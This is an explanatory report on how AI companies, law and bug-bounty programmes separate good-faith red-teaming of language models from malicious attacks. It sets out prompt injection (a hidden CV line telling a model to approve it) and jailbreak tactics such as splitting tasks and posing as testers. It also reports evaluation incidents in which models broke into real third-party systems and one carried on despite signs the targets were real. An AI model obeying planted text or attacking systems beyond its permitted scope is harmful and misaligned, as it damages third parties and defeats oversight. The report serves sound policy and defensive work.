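# Good-faith testing and abusive attacks on AI systems: safe harbours, bug bounties and red-team rewards

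## Why testing and attacking look alike

Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can write about almost anything, including things their makers don't want them to share, such as recipes for poisons or working malware. The companies train their models to refuse such requests, and many also filter inputs and outputs. People have been trying to get past these barriers since chatbots became popular in late 2022. Some want to find weak spots and report them to the company, some do it for fun, and others want the harmful material.

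A company has good reason to listen to people who report weak spots and to shut out people who exploit them, but it has to tell them apart first. *Good-faith testing* means attacking a system to find and report flaws, while taking care to avoid harm and using the results mainly to improve safety, a definition adapted from US prosecutors. A *malicious attack* is an attempt to obtain harmful help, steal data, damage others or extort the provider. A *frivolous probe* is meant neither to cause harm nor to produce a useful finding; the usual example is getting a chatbot to swear. All three definitions depend on the person's intent, which the company has to judge from the text it receives.

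### The terms

A *usage policy* is a company's list of what people may and may not do with its models. It generally forbids more than the law does. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) notes that breaking the usage policy also breaks the terms of service, so the company may close the account or take legal action. A *jailbreak* is an input that makes a model give an answer its rules forbid. A *universal jailbreak* is a single technique that works across a wide range of forbidden questions.

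In a *prompt injection*, a third party plants text where an AI system will read it, and the system then acts against its user's interests. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score job applications. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to approve it, and the model treats the line as an instruction.

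*Red teaming* takes its name from war games, in which a red team plays the enemy. With AI, it means testing a system by acting like an adversary, whether or not the company has asked for it. People use the term loosely. One practitioner interviewed for *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) took it to mean using one language model to attack another, while *Summon a Demon and Bind it* (Inie, Stray and Derczynski, 2023) defines it as something people do by hand and without malice.

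A *vulnerability disclosure policy* sets out what outsiders may test, how to report any flaws they find and when they may publish them. A *bug bounty* is a standing or time-limited offer to pay outsiders for flaw reports that meet published rules.

### One question from three people

Suppose a usage policy forbids instructions for making a certain toxic gas, but a published jailbreak gets them anyway. A tester, a joker and a poisoner each paste it in word for word and get the same answer. The tester then reports the failure to the company, the joker posts a screenshot, and the poisoner buys the ingredients.

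Inie and colleagues spoke to 28 people who were attacking language models in the winter of 2022–23. One game the interviewees described was getting a model to explain how to cook methamphetamine. Most attacked models for fun. Other motives included curiosity, worry about what the models might do and, for some, the hope of a job or a viral post. None admitted to wanting to do harm, though the researchers concede that nobody was likely to confess a crime to them.

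The company sees the prompt, the answer and account data such as an e-mail address, a rough location, earlier conversations and perhaps a payment card. It learns much more about its users than the maker of a word processor does because, as Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) explains, people need an account to reach the models. But the company doesn't see why someone sent the prompt or where the answer went afterwards.

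Before typing a word, a tester may have joined the company's bounty programme, applied for a researcher account or written down a plan of what to try. Any of these would be some evidence of good faith, but hobbyists often have none. Most of the people Inie and colleagues interviewed kept no orderly record even of their prompts, though many thought they should. Both the poisoner and a tester who is afraid of losing a main account may hide behind a new account and a false location.

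During the exchange, the follow-up questions are probably the best clue to someone's intent. A joker stops after getting a line worth sharing, while a poisoner asks about quantities and what to do if a step fails. A careful tester may ask some of the same questions, though, to find out whether a model that broke its rules gave usable information or nonsense. Persistence doesn't reliably separate testers from attackers either. David C advises operators to log failed attempts to use a system's tools, since an attacker will probably have to refine the attack, but testers refine theirs too. Skill doesn't seem to be a reliable sign either. Anthropic, the company behind Claude, studied 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, and reported patterns that cast doubt on the old assumption that technical sophistication shows how dangerous an attacker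 is.

What senders say about their own intent doesn't reliably distinguish testing from attacking. *OpenSafeIntent* (2026), a collection of test prompts, holds the task fixed and varies only the intent, from benign through ambiguous to malicious, on the principle that the right response changes with intent even when the capability does not. This is a sensible way to check whether a model reacts to intent or merely to an alarming topic. However, the stated intent in a test set is true by construction, whereas in real use a poisoner can copy a tester's wording.

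Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, acknowledges that Claude typically cannot verify such claims. It suggests imagining 1,000 different users sending the same message and choosing the best reply for all of them together. If the message asks which household chemicals make a dangerous gas, most of the thousand are probably curious or cautious, and a plain safety answer gives the rest little they could not find elsewhere. The method suits replies, which are in effect policies for everyone who sends that message, but it helps much less with decisions about accounts, since a ban affects one person.

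The clearest evidence of intent comes afterwards, if the tester sends a report. A transcript sent promptly and privately is strong evidence of good faith, though a poisoner could send one too. Silence is weaker evidence, because the tester may still be writing up the findings or may have found no address to send them to. The joker's screenshot can also help developers. Inie and colleagues describe how collections of jailbreaks that a few enthusiasts put online became a resource for the model developers themselves. But a public screenshot can just as easily teach the next poisoner, and the company may never learn what a poisoner does with the model's answer.

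People can also move from jailbreaking models for fun to paid testing without having to change their prompts. Forbes BiH's *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini* profiles Bettridge, a 23-year-old security engineer who began jailbreaking models because he found it funny to watch them fail. He later entered more than 1,000 challenges on a platform where the startup Gray Swan has outsiders attack the leading models, and made $10,000.

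### How AI flaws differ from software bugs

*Securing AI*, by CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, recounts how computer security has developed practices for dealing with well-meaning intruders over some 40 years. In outline, a researcher who finds a bug tells the vendor privately, the vendor writes a patch, and the researcher publishes after an agreed period, usually 90 days. AI has no process as settled as this, and *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) describes the reporting of AI harms as largely ad hoc. AI could borrow much of the security process, but the fit would be imperfect because AI flaws differ from software bugs.

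A model usually picks each next word partly by chance, so a jailbreak prompt that succeeds once may fail on the next ten tries. Someone checking an ordinary bug report can often follow the steps and watch the program crash, but with a jailbreak they may get a refusal and conclude that the report was false. The tester therefore has to run the attack many times to show how often it works, and abuse filters are designed to catch people who repeatedly send forbidden requests.

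Many AI flaws also cannot be fixed with a few lines of code. Programmers can stop SQL injection, an attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command, by making the database treat whatever a visitor types as data. David C argues that prompt injection may never have such a fix, because a language model makes no inherent distinction between data and instructions. The problem extends beyond prompt injection. In *A Structured Approach to Identifying and Characterizing AI Vulnerabilities*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Alhajjar, Romanosky and colleagues (2026) examined generative AI systems component by component and identified 31 classes of vulnerability. Many of these are only partly patchable, and some can persist from one model version to the next.

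The 90-day disclosure deadline is based on the expectation that a fix will be ready by then. If there is no fix, publishing on day 91 makes a working attack public, but staying silent indefinitely leaves users unaware of a risk. CSET recommended that disclosures prioritise measures to limit the damage over patches, and inform users as well as vendors.

Flaws may also transfer between models. CyberScoop's *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards*, a podcast episode from September 2026, deals with jailbreaks that researchers found on small, downloadable models and that then worked on the most advanced systems. A tester who reports such a flaw to only one company leaves the others exposed, but that company's permission does not cover trying the prompt on a rival's model. Shared software components create a similar problem, but it is possible to list the products that contain a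 faulty component, whereas nobody knows whether a jailbreak works on another model until they try it. CSET pointed out that vendors often tailor a machine-learning system to each user, so a flaw in one copy may be missing from another.

For testers and attackers, the most important difference between AI flaws and traditional security flaws is what they let people do. Computer security rules mostly cover getting into a machine or a file without permission. A jailbreaker typically logs in to an ordinary account and types a prompt that produces text the company did not want written. (Prompt injection is closer to a traditional security breach, since it involves an intruder and often a theft.) When Longpre and colleagues reviewed the protections that AI companies offered researchers in early 2024, they found them closely tied to traditional security issues such as unauthorised account access.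 OpenAI had widened its protections after reading a draft of their proposal.

Severity is also harder to judge. One person Inie and colleagues interviewed saw no harm in a private chatbot being rude to its only reader, but saw real harm once people could trick a social-media bot into insulting strangers. Proof of a content flaw can also be dangerous. A researcher can prove a hole in a bank's website by breaking into a dummy account, but a tester who proves that a model gives out instructions for the gas then has those instructions.

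### Two ways of getting it wrong

A company that cannot see a person's purpose will sometimes misjudge it, and may punish a useful tester or protect an attacker. If the evidence stays the same, stricter enforcement will protect fewer attackers but punish more useful testers.

Midjourney, which runs an image generator, repeatedly suspended an artist who had shown that the system had what he called a "visual plagiarism problem". Longpre and colleagues, who include the artist, say that without refunds such suspensions soon cost hundreds of dollars. They add that uncertainty about reprisals may lead other researchers to test milder attacks and study less important risks. This also harms ordinary users later, because the flaw stays open and the terms of service don't deter the people exploiting it.

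It can be impossible for outsiders to tell whether a company has made this mistake. Kiến Thức's *ChatGPT, Gemini và Claude có thể khóa tài khoản vì lý do* reports that a security researcher known as log4j lost his ChatGPT account for "Cyber Abuse" after posting about taking administrator control of a Samsung television to see what data it collected. He denies using OpenAI's tools to find or exploit vulnerabilities. OpenAI had not confirmed which activity led to the flag.

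Governments may be able to make the same mistake on a larger scale. In June 2026 the United States blocked foreign access to two of Anthropic's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, reportedly over a jailbreak, and Anthropic switched both off for everyone. Techzine's *'Fix this code'* reports that the security expert Katie Moussouris, who says she is the only outsider to have read the underlying report, denies there was a jailbreak. She says researchers asked Fable 5 for a security review of code with known flaws, which it refused, and then asked it to fix the code, which it did. She regards that as everyday defensive work and warns that the ban hurt defenders more than attackers, who could use models it did not cover. Moussouris was also campaigning against the ban, so her account is not neutral, but the episode shows how differently people can interpret the same few prompts.

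When a company shelters an attacker, the harm falls mainly on people who may never have used the model. According to Anthropic, the operators of a 2025 espionage campaign against targets such as companies and government agencies got Claude to take part by splitting the work into small, innocent-looking tasks and posing as testers. They told Claude that it worked for a legitimate cybersecurity firm and was doing defensive testing. Serious misuse continued after that campaign. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas of harm, including fraud, surveillance and biology.

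How much suspicion is reasonable depends on what could go wrong. Anthropic holds that Claude should refuse some tasks even if only one sender in a million could use them to hurt others, and should carry out other tasks even if most senders mean ill, because the possible harm is small. Companies probably also lean towards suspicion for the less principled reason that the press is more likely to report on an attacker they protected than on a tester they discouraged. Where the possible harm is gravest, they may act without knowing whether a user means harm. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* describes several users who had bypassed Anthropic's geographic restrictions and disguised the purpose of their work. One wanted help with a grant proposal for modifying the chikungunya virus, which can be legitimate science. Anthropic could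 not determine whether these users meant harm, and closed their accounts because of the combination of sensitive subject and concealment.

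## How good faith is defined

A tester's intent can't be observed directly, so a rule about good faith has to specify what counts as evidence of it. Several of the best-known rules build on one sentence in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Department of Justice Announces New Policy for Charging Cases*, a May 2022 press release. The policy directed prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, but defendants can't rely on it in court. *DOJ’s Revised Prosecutorial Guidelines* (2022), a client note from the law firm Crowell & Moring, traces the sentence to the Register of Copyrights, who recommended it in October 2021 in a rulemaking on the digital locks that protect copyrighted works.

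Under the definition, a person must access a computer "solely" for good-faith testing, investigation or correction of a security flaw. They must work in a way "designed to avoid any harm to individuals or the public", and they must use what they learn "primarily" to make that class of product, or the people who use it, safer. The definition is a little circular, since it explains good-faith research as access for "good-faith testing".

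### Purpose, manner and use

"Solely" is the strictest word in the definition. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, objected that people who find and report flaws often also want something else, such as payment or a talk at a hacker conference, and that prosecutors could use this against them. Read literally, the word would exclude every bounty hunter, but prosecutors probably won't read it that way. Foley & Lardner, another law firm, argues in *New DOJ CFAA Enforcement Policy Offers Solace* that taking part in a traditional bug bounty should carry no risk under the policy, because a company that offers a reward in advance is not a victim of extortion.

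Testers can offer only indirect evidence of their purpose, such as a written plan or notes on what each attempt was meant to show. Anything that has no use in testing counts against them. README's *How far can 'good-faith' hacking go* describes the hacker Max Butler, who in 1998 released a worm that broke into servers and installed a security patch, but also left him a back door. The back door could not have counted as "correction". The patching might have, though even that is doubtful. Harley Geiger of the security company Rapid7 told README that nobody had tested the definition in court and that it was unclear whether it covered such active repairs, while Andrew Crocker of the EFF took "correction" to mean research towards a patch.

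The manner test depends on the tester's precautions, because it uses the word "designed". A careful tester can therefore pass it even after accidentally crashing a server, while recklessness can fail it even if nobody is hurt. It is less clear how much care is enough. Orin Kerr, a law professor at Berkeley, told Krebs on Security, a cybercrime news site, that the line between legitimate research and the rest was "still murky". The site gives the example of a researcher who finds a hole that exposes every customer record in a database. Retrieving a few records is enough to prove the hole exists, yet some researchers download every file on the server.

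Evidence of how someone tested a system is mostly in the logs, which record how much data they took, how hard they pushed the system and when they stopped. For a language model, testing in good faith might mean using one's own account, trying a prompt injection on one's own mailbox rather than a stranger's, and stopping once the model has clearly given usable information.

"Primarily", in the use test, is looser than "solely", so a researcher may put the finding on a CV as long as safety comes first. The finding is supposed to benefit the users of a whole class of products. The definition leaves out the company's own interests, so a warning that embarrasses the company can still pass. A dated report, letters about a fix and a published version that omits the dangerous details would all be good evidence, but none of it exists during testing, so for days or weeks the tester can offer only an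 intention to report.

### What companies changed

HackerOne, which hosts bounty programmes for other organisations, offers them a ready-made statement called the Gold Standard Safe Harbor. It now has a separate one for AI research. The Gold Standard's definition of good faith follows the Justice Department's almost word for word, and HackerOne was already using the same text in October 2022. HackerOne's additions are mostly procedural. Under the statement, research done for extortion is not in good faith, and researchers who are unsure whether something is allowed should ask first. If the two sides later disagree about whether the work was done in good faith, they should refer to common best practice in security research. The organisation should not decide alone, and it may not withdraw the protection retroactively.

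Relying on best practice to settle disputes is reasonable in ordinary computer security, but AI has few settled practices. Longpre and colleagues, drawing on informal talks among themselves and with others in the field, reported that impressions of the basic norms varied widely, including whether to warn a company before publishing, which kinds of red teaming were acceptable and whether to release the prompts. Two people who disagree about a jailbreak may therefore find no best practice that settles the question, and HackerOne doesn't name anyone to decide it.

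IBM (2025) adapts the same sentence in its Safe Harbor Policy of 20 February. It drops the word "correction", so the policy presumably does not protect an outsider who repairs one of IBM's servers unasked, and it adds IBM to the list of those whom the testing must not harm. Testers must tell IBM about a problem as soon as possible and go no further than they need to confirm that it exists. They may not copy data out, set up lasting access or move on to other systems. If they come across sensitive data, such as personal details or trade secrets, they must stop, notify IBM and show the data to nobody else. IBM also rules out attempts to overload a network, physical break-ins, phishing and "any other non-technical vulnerability testing". It is unclear whether persuading a chatbot to break its rules would count as non-technical, since the list was plainly written with other kinds of testing in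 mind.

Longpre and colleagues addressed that gap by extending the definition from security flaws to any unwanted behaviour that a company's usage policy normally forbids, and called the result safety research. The policy would still list what ordinary users must not do, but testers could also use it as a list of behaviours worth trying to provoke. Someone who gets a model to write hate speech may not have found a flaw under the security definition, but would be doing research under the extended one, provided that they keep to duties much like IBM's: stay within scope, report promptly, leave other people's data alone, and keep the details confidential for an agreed period.

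Extending good faith to safety research makes harm harder to define. IBM's testers can mostly avoid harm by leaving data and services as they found them. Safety researchers set out to produce harmful material, so for them avoiding harm has to mean controlling what happens to that material. Producing some of it may be a crime whatever the purpose, as Longpre and colleagues acknowledge, and a company can't waive criminal law.

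### Motive and conduct

A rule can judge testers by their motives or by their actions. Motive seems closer to what people care about, since most of us would more readily forgive someone who meant to help but was careless than someone who stole carefully. The Justice Department considers both. Crowell & Moring quotes its manual for prosecutors as requiring evidence that the person's conduct consisted of good-faith research and that the person intended it to. Motive is harder for a company's abuse team to judge, because the team has only some logs and perhaps an apologetic e-mail, while prosecutors can obtain private messages and question witnesses.

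This is the main reason workable rules rely on conduct. Testers can also check before they start whether their plans comply with a conduct rule, such as an instruction not to copy customer data, whereas they can't look up whether their motives are pure enough. A conduct rule also treats a hobbyist with no employer the same as a professor. Even the ban on extortion, which looks like a rule about motive, depends in practice on conduct, because the finder has to make a demand.

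Following an earlier proposal for research on social media, Longpre and colleagues argue that protection should depend on the conditions of access rather than on who gets access, with conduct judged afterwards. They say attackers would gain nothing from this protection, since attackers could not show that they had kept to the conditions.

Judging good faith by conduct is more convincing for software than for language models. An intruder who followed IBM's rules would stop at the first proof of a vulnerability, copy nothing and gain very little. But someone who wanted a recipe for poison could follow every rule for testing a model, report the flaw promptly and courteously, and still have the recipe. For the most serious subjects, a company may therefore want to know who is testing as well as how.

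Conduct rules are also hard on people who mean well and overstep. Researchers regularly tell Krebs on Security that they have found a flaw and fear a lawsuit, often because they know they went slightly too far. IBM softens its rules a little by asking testers to make "every effort" to avoid disruption, so a tester who tries and still causes some has not necessarily broken them.

### Who decides

In early 2024 Longpre and colleagues found that Meta and Anthropic reserved "final and sole discretion for whether you are acting in good faith". They considered removing that discretion the most important condition of a legal safe harbour. The company is a party to the dispute, and an expensive or humiliating finding gives it a reason to find fault with the tester. Testers also can't tell beforehand whether the promise covers them. HackerOne also opposes this discretion, because a company's first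 reaction to a test may not reflect the good-faith standard. IBM's policy omits the phrase but requires testers to give the company a reasonable time, "as defined by IBM", to fix a flaw before they publish.

Companies have reasons for wanting to make the final decision about who is acting in good faith. Foley & Lardner warned that criminals might use the Justice Department's policy as cover, and advised businesses to treat every contact from a self-described researcher as a potential security incident. The warning was sound, because the spies who misused Claude in 2025 claimed to be doing defensive testing. If a company published a complete account of how it recognises good faith, impostors would study it. Some of the company's evidence, such as links between accounts, loses value once outsiders know about it. A company also can't wait for a panel to convene while someone is emptying a database.

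All of this supports letting a company act first much more strongly than it supports giving the company the final say. A company could cut off an account within minutes and still have to justify the decision later, under published criteria, to someone who doesn't work for it. Objections to "sole discretion" are mostly about the company being the only judge, and companies could give that up and still be able to stop an attack.

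### Four cases

Suppose a university team sends a model several thousand prompts designed to draw out hate speech. The team uses its own accounts, reports the results and publishes after 90 days, leaving out the worst outputs. Its members also hope for promotion, but that would count against them only under a very literal reading of "solely", and the team does well on how it tests and how it uses the results. The study is a clear example of good faith as Longpre and colleagues define it, but it may fall outside IBM's definition altogether because hateful text is not obviously a security flaw. Researchers who act responsibly can also still lose their accounts. By 2024, Longpre and colleagues knew of cases in which Midjourney, OpenAI, Anthropic and Inflection had suspended people doing research in the public interest.

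A hobbyist who posts a jailbreak for fun fails the purpose test, because amusement is not testing, and probably fails the use test too. That doesn't make the hobbyist malicious. The definitions only separate people who act in good faith from everyone else, and many people in the second group are harmless. The size of the possible harm matters more here than the label. If the jailbreak makes a chatbot swear, it is a frivolous probe, and the company can ignore it or quietly fix it. If the same person posts a universal jailbreak because it is funny, every reader who wants to poison someone gets a tool, even though the hobbyist meant no harm.

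The easiest case to judge is a finder who demands payment for silence. The Justice Department and HackerOne both exclude extortion from good faith, whatever the finder calls it. Foley & Lardner regard a similar practice as a grey area. Some researchers look for flaws at companies with no bounty programme, offer to reveal them for a fee, and publish them if the company declines. Crowell & Moring describe a bolder version among cryptocurrency hackers, who "prove" a flaw by moving the assets to themselves and demand a bounty before returning them.

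It helps to ask what the finder will do if the company refuses to pay. A finder who would send the report anyway is asking for a reward, while one who will post the jailbreak unless paid is making a threat. A finder who offers to tell nobody at all in return for money fails the use test even without a threat, because the flaw stays open and users don't learn about it.

It is harder to judge a bounty participant who tests within the programme's scope and reports a flaw, but then tires of waiting and publishes it online. The Justice Department's definition contains no timetable, so publishing early is not bad faith in itself, and if the company was ignoring a flaw that put people at risk, a public warning might serve users better than silence. But early publication does break the usual rules. IBM recommends that researchers wait until at least 30 days after the public release of a fix. If an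 AI flaw never gets a complete fix, a participant following that recommendation could never publish it.

Much then depends on what the participant published. The participant can easily defend a statement that a weakness exists, with advice on how to limit the damage, but not a working jailbreak. Either way, losing the bounty seems a fair penalty for breaking the programme's rules. HackerOne's ban on withdrawing protection retroactively suggests that the earlier testing should stay protected, even if the company is right to be angry about the publication.

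### Authorised tests that reached outsiders

In 2026, AI companies' own good faith as testers came into question. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during tests of their hacking ability. Each test was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model has to break into a practice machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied the test environments. In the most serious case, a model reached a database holding several hundred rows of real data.

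Anthropic had searched for such cases after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs. It stopped all its cyber evaluations on the first day of the review, and notified Irregular and the three organisations four days later. The two organisations it managed to reach had not noticed anything. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January 2026, which its first search had missed.

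Meta disclosed a similar breach on 5 August. In a statement quoted by The News, it said that a misconfiguration by Irregular had given one of its models internet access, and that the model had exploited a flaw in a third party's service. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* confirms that the access was unintentional and that more than one customer was affected. Irregular's engineers had also invented a company name for one exercise without realising that it matched a real web domain, and some models targeted the real domain. Irregular says that such incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations. It traces the issue to a single scenario, whereas Anthropic describes three incidents, each in a different scenario.

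These tests easily meet the standard for purpose, since finding out how well a model can hack before releasing it is about as good a reason for testing as anyone could have. They also do well on how the findings were used, because Anthropic notified those affected and published an account that was unflattering to itself. The problem is the manner of testing, because Anthropic and Irregular could authorise attacks on their own practice machines but not on anyone else's.

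The tests were "designed to avoid any harm" if the phrase requires only a sincere plan, since the plan was to keep the models offline, but not if it requires adequate precautions. By its own account, Anthropic could have checked every route to the internet beforehand and watched the logs as the tests ran. None of the prompts told the models which systems were in scope. The companies had also removed the usual safeguards against misuse to measure what the models could do, which left containment as the main protection. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) quotes Matthew Mittelsteadt of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy as calling cutting off the internet a matter of "basic control measures". The stricter reading is better, because the looser one would excuse anyone who meant well, however careless they were.

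A model's stated beliefs, like a person's claim to be only testing, are an unreliable guide to good faith. Anthropic's first explanation for the models' behaviour relied heavily on their written statements that they were in a simulation. It later conceded that it should not have made such strong claims on that basis. When it replayed parts of the run involving Mythos 5 with clearer signs that the targets were real, the model mostly carried on, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now describes the behaviour as partly reckless.

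In defence of risky tests, Irregular fairly argues that real attackers use the internet, so a test without it can underestimate what a model would do in their hands. But this supports controlled access with a clear list of permitted targets, and the models had neither. Irregular has since disabled the evaluation and promised to recheck its invented names before each run. Semafor reports that Irregular has also cut off all internet access until it has a new way to contain models.

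US senator Lisa Blunt Rochester (2026) wrote to Meta that misconfigurations are "unacceptable when the stakes are this high", and demanded federal standards for testing and containment. She is right that a good purpose does not excuse poor containment. Good faith depends on how a test is run as well as why, and an organisation whose database a model opened has the same damage to repair whatever the tester intended. Purpose should still affect how the tester is treated. A company that finds its own mistake, reports it within days and helps with the repairs deserves different treatment from a malicious intruder. Outside researchers can't count on the same understanding. If one of them took data from IBM's systems in the sincere belief that it was an exercise, IBM's policy would not protect them, because it does not authorise any test that takes data out, and it makes no exception for honest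 mistakes.

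## What the law permits and forbids

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), a US law from the 1980s, forbids intentionally accessing a "protected computer" without authorisation or beyond the limits of one's authorisation. In practice, almost any computer on the internet counts as protected. *Tool or Intruder* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Ropes & Gray, notes that the Act carries criminal penalties and lets some victims sue. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), a private plaintiff must prove that the defendant intentionally accessed the computer without proper authorisation, obtained information from it, and caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year.

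The Act has no exemption for research, as *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (2025) points out. It is also very broad. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes how companies came to favour it in business and workplace disputes that had little to do with hacking, while prosecutors gained wide discretion over whom to charge. For years the lower courts disagreed about whether breaking a website's terms of service was enough to break the Act. The question matters to people who test AI systems because a jailbreak nearly always breaks the terms.

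### Authorisation and the public chatbot

The Supreme Court first interpreted the Act in 2021, in *Van Buren v. United States*. A police sergeant in Georgia had taken money to look up a licence plate in a police database. His department's rules forbade such searches, but his login was valid. The Court held that he had not broken the Act, because it covers people who enter parts of a computer that are closed to them, not people who use an open part for a bad reason. The Court compared this test to checking whether a gate is up or down. In a footnote, it declined to say whether a contract can close a gate or only a technical barrier can.

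Someone who signs up for a chatbot and types a jailbreak looks a lot like the sergeant, who also had a valid login and a forbidden purpose. A company could argue that its filters and safety training are gates that the jailbreak opens, but this argument is weak for most jailbreaks. The model usually composes a recipe for poison on request, using the same part of the system that composes everyone else's answers, rather than retrieving it from a restricted file. The argument is stronger if an attacker extracts something the system stores, such as another customer's data.

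Most of the scholarship favours testers but offers them no guarantees. *Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research* (2020), written while *Van Buren* was pending, argued for a narrow reading of the Act because a broad one would turn breaches of contract into crimes. In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, Henderson and Lemley (2024) think the Act offers AI companies only limited help, and consider it a stretch to call a prompt "hacking". *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* cites a rule of thumb from Park and Albert that researchers do not violate the Act if everything they access is either public or open to credentials issued to them. But it adds that how the Act applies to adversarial attacks on AI "remains a significant open question".

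The amount of loss may decide some cases before a court reaches that question. In *Van Buren* the Supreme Court remarked that the Act's definitions of loss and damage focus on technological harms, such as corrupted files. Some courts have since used remarks in that decision to stop civil claims. A company that spends heavily on investigating an intrusion can still count that cost as loss, but it would struggle to show $5,000 of loss if a user had only made its chatbot write a rude poem.

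A ban weakens a tester's legal position. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that Power Ventures accessed Facebook without authorisation when it continued after receiving a cease-and-desist letter. A court might treat an automatic suspension notice differently, because it is less explicit than a lawyer's letter. Still, a tester who opens a second account after the company has personally told them to stay away can no longer claim that access was open to them.

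### Agents and planted text

AI agents make it harder to say who has accessed a computer. Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity over a browser assistant that shopped on Amazon's site for users, inside their password-protected accounts. A district court ordered Perplexity to stop, reasoning that Amazon had not authorised the access even if its customers had. On 4 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit set that order aside. It read "access" as "entering a computer system itself" and held that the user had done this, with the agent's help.

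The decision depended on how the assistant worked. Cooley explains that it took screenshots on the user's machine and sent them to Perplexity, whose servers sent back instructions. Perplexity never communicated directly with Amazon's servers. The court said the result might differ for an agent with more autonomy, or one whose maker contacted the website directly. The court was ruling only on a preliminary injunction, so it assessed who was likely to win without finally deciding the case.

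By the same reasoning, a tester who points an automated attack tool at a chatbot is probably the one accessing it, not the tool's maker. This reasoning is harder to apply to prompt injection. If a stranger plants text in a web page that causes someone's agent to copy out private files, the user's agent has accessed the files, but the user is the victim. Holding the user responsible would be perverse, and a court would surely look for a way to hold the person who planted the text responsible instead. The judges in the Amazon case had no reason to say how, since the assistant was doing what its users wanted.

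In 2025, OpenEvidence, which runs a medical AI service for doctors, sued three competitors in cases that might have produced a ruling on prompt attacks. Its *Complaint for Misappropriation of Trade Secrets* (2025) against Pathway Medical alleged that the defendants had used stolen credentials and prompt injection to get at its technology. It claimed violations of the CFAA and copyright law, as well as breach of contract. The "injection" came from the user, so in this report's terms it was closer to a jailbreak. Pathway answered that the CFAA does not apply to public websites. *Health Tech Startup Alleges Doximity Used Prompt Injection* reports that Pathway also accused OpenEvidence of opening accounts on Pathway's platform under false pretences to compare the two products.

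No court settled the point in that case. OpenEvidence dropped it in October 2025 after Doximity, another defendant, bought Pathway, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition* (2025) reports, though OpenEvidence said it would press the same allegations against Doximity. It then settled with the third competitor, Veracity Health, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Settles AI Prompt-Hack Suit Against Veracity Health* (2025). Even a ruling for OpenEvidence might have offered little guidance on ordinary testers, because it is much easier to make a case against a competitor using someone else's credentials than against a researcher using their own.

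### What the 2022 policy does

Besides protecting good-faith security research, the Justice Department's 2022 policy tells federal prosecutors not to charge people merely for breaking the terms of service of a website open to the public, for instance by using a false name on a dating site. For someone who jailbreaks a chatbot, this instruction may matter more than the protection for research, because it covers people who do it for fun as well as testers, whether or not the flaw is a security flaw. But if a company has clearly withdrawn its permission, for example in a written demand that the person received and understood, prosecutors may treat any later access as unauthorised.

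The policy guides prosecutors' choices but doesn't change the CFAA. A later administration can withdraw it, and a defendant can't ask a judge to enforce it. An earlier charging policy wasn't binding either, and *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* notes that this allowed a constitutional challenge to the CFAA to go ahead. Binding assurances from the government would have given the researchers who sued less reason to fear prosecution.

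The policy also does not bind anyone outside the federal government. A company can sue under the CFAA over conduct that the Justice Department would never charge. State prosecutors can use their own computer-crime laws, some of which are wider. California's, for example, defines "access" more broadly than the CFAA, although the Ninth Circuit thought Amazon's claim under it was likely to fail for the same reason as its federal claim.

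So the policy greatly reduces the risk of prison, the least likely danger, but leaves the more likely ones unchanged. A hobbyist threatened by a company's lawyers may be fairly sure of winning in court, but can rarely afford to fight the case.

### Copyright law and digital locks

Testers also worried about Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998. As the U.S. Copyright Office (2024) explains, the section bans most circumvention, which means getting around a digital lock that "effectively controls access" to a copyrighted work. Congress was thinking of pirated films and music, but software is copyrighted too, so someone who breaks a digital lock to study a program may violate the section without copying anything. Every three years the Librarian of Congress can grant temporary exemptions, on the advice of the Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office.

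In the 2024 round of the Section 1201 rulemaking, the Hacking Policy Council (an industry group) and several academics supported an exemption for research on the "trustworthiness" of AI systems, including bias and harmful output. The Register advised against it, and the Librarian accepted her advice in full, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Final Rule Published in Ninth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding* (2024). IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) quotes Suzy Wilson of the Copyright Office, who said this was not a judgement on the research itself, which "simply is not within the scope of 1201".

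In the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), the Register explained the refusal by going through three kinds of barrier that the researchers said they had to get around: account requirements, rate limits and the safeguards on the model itself.

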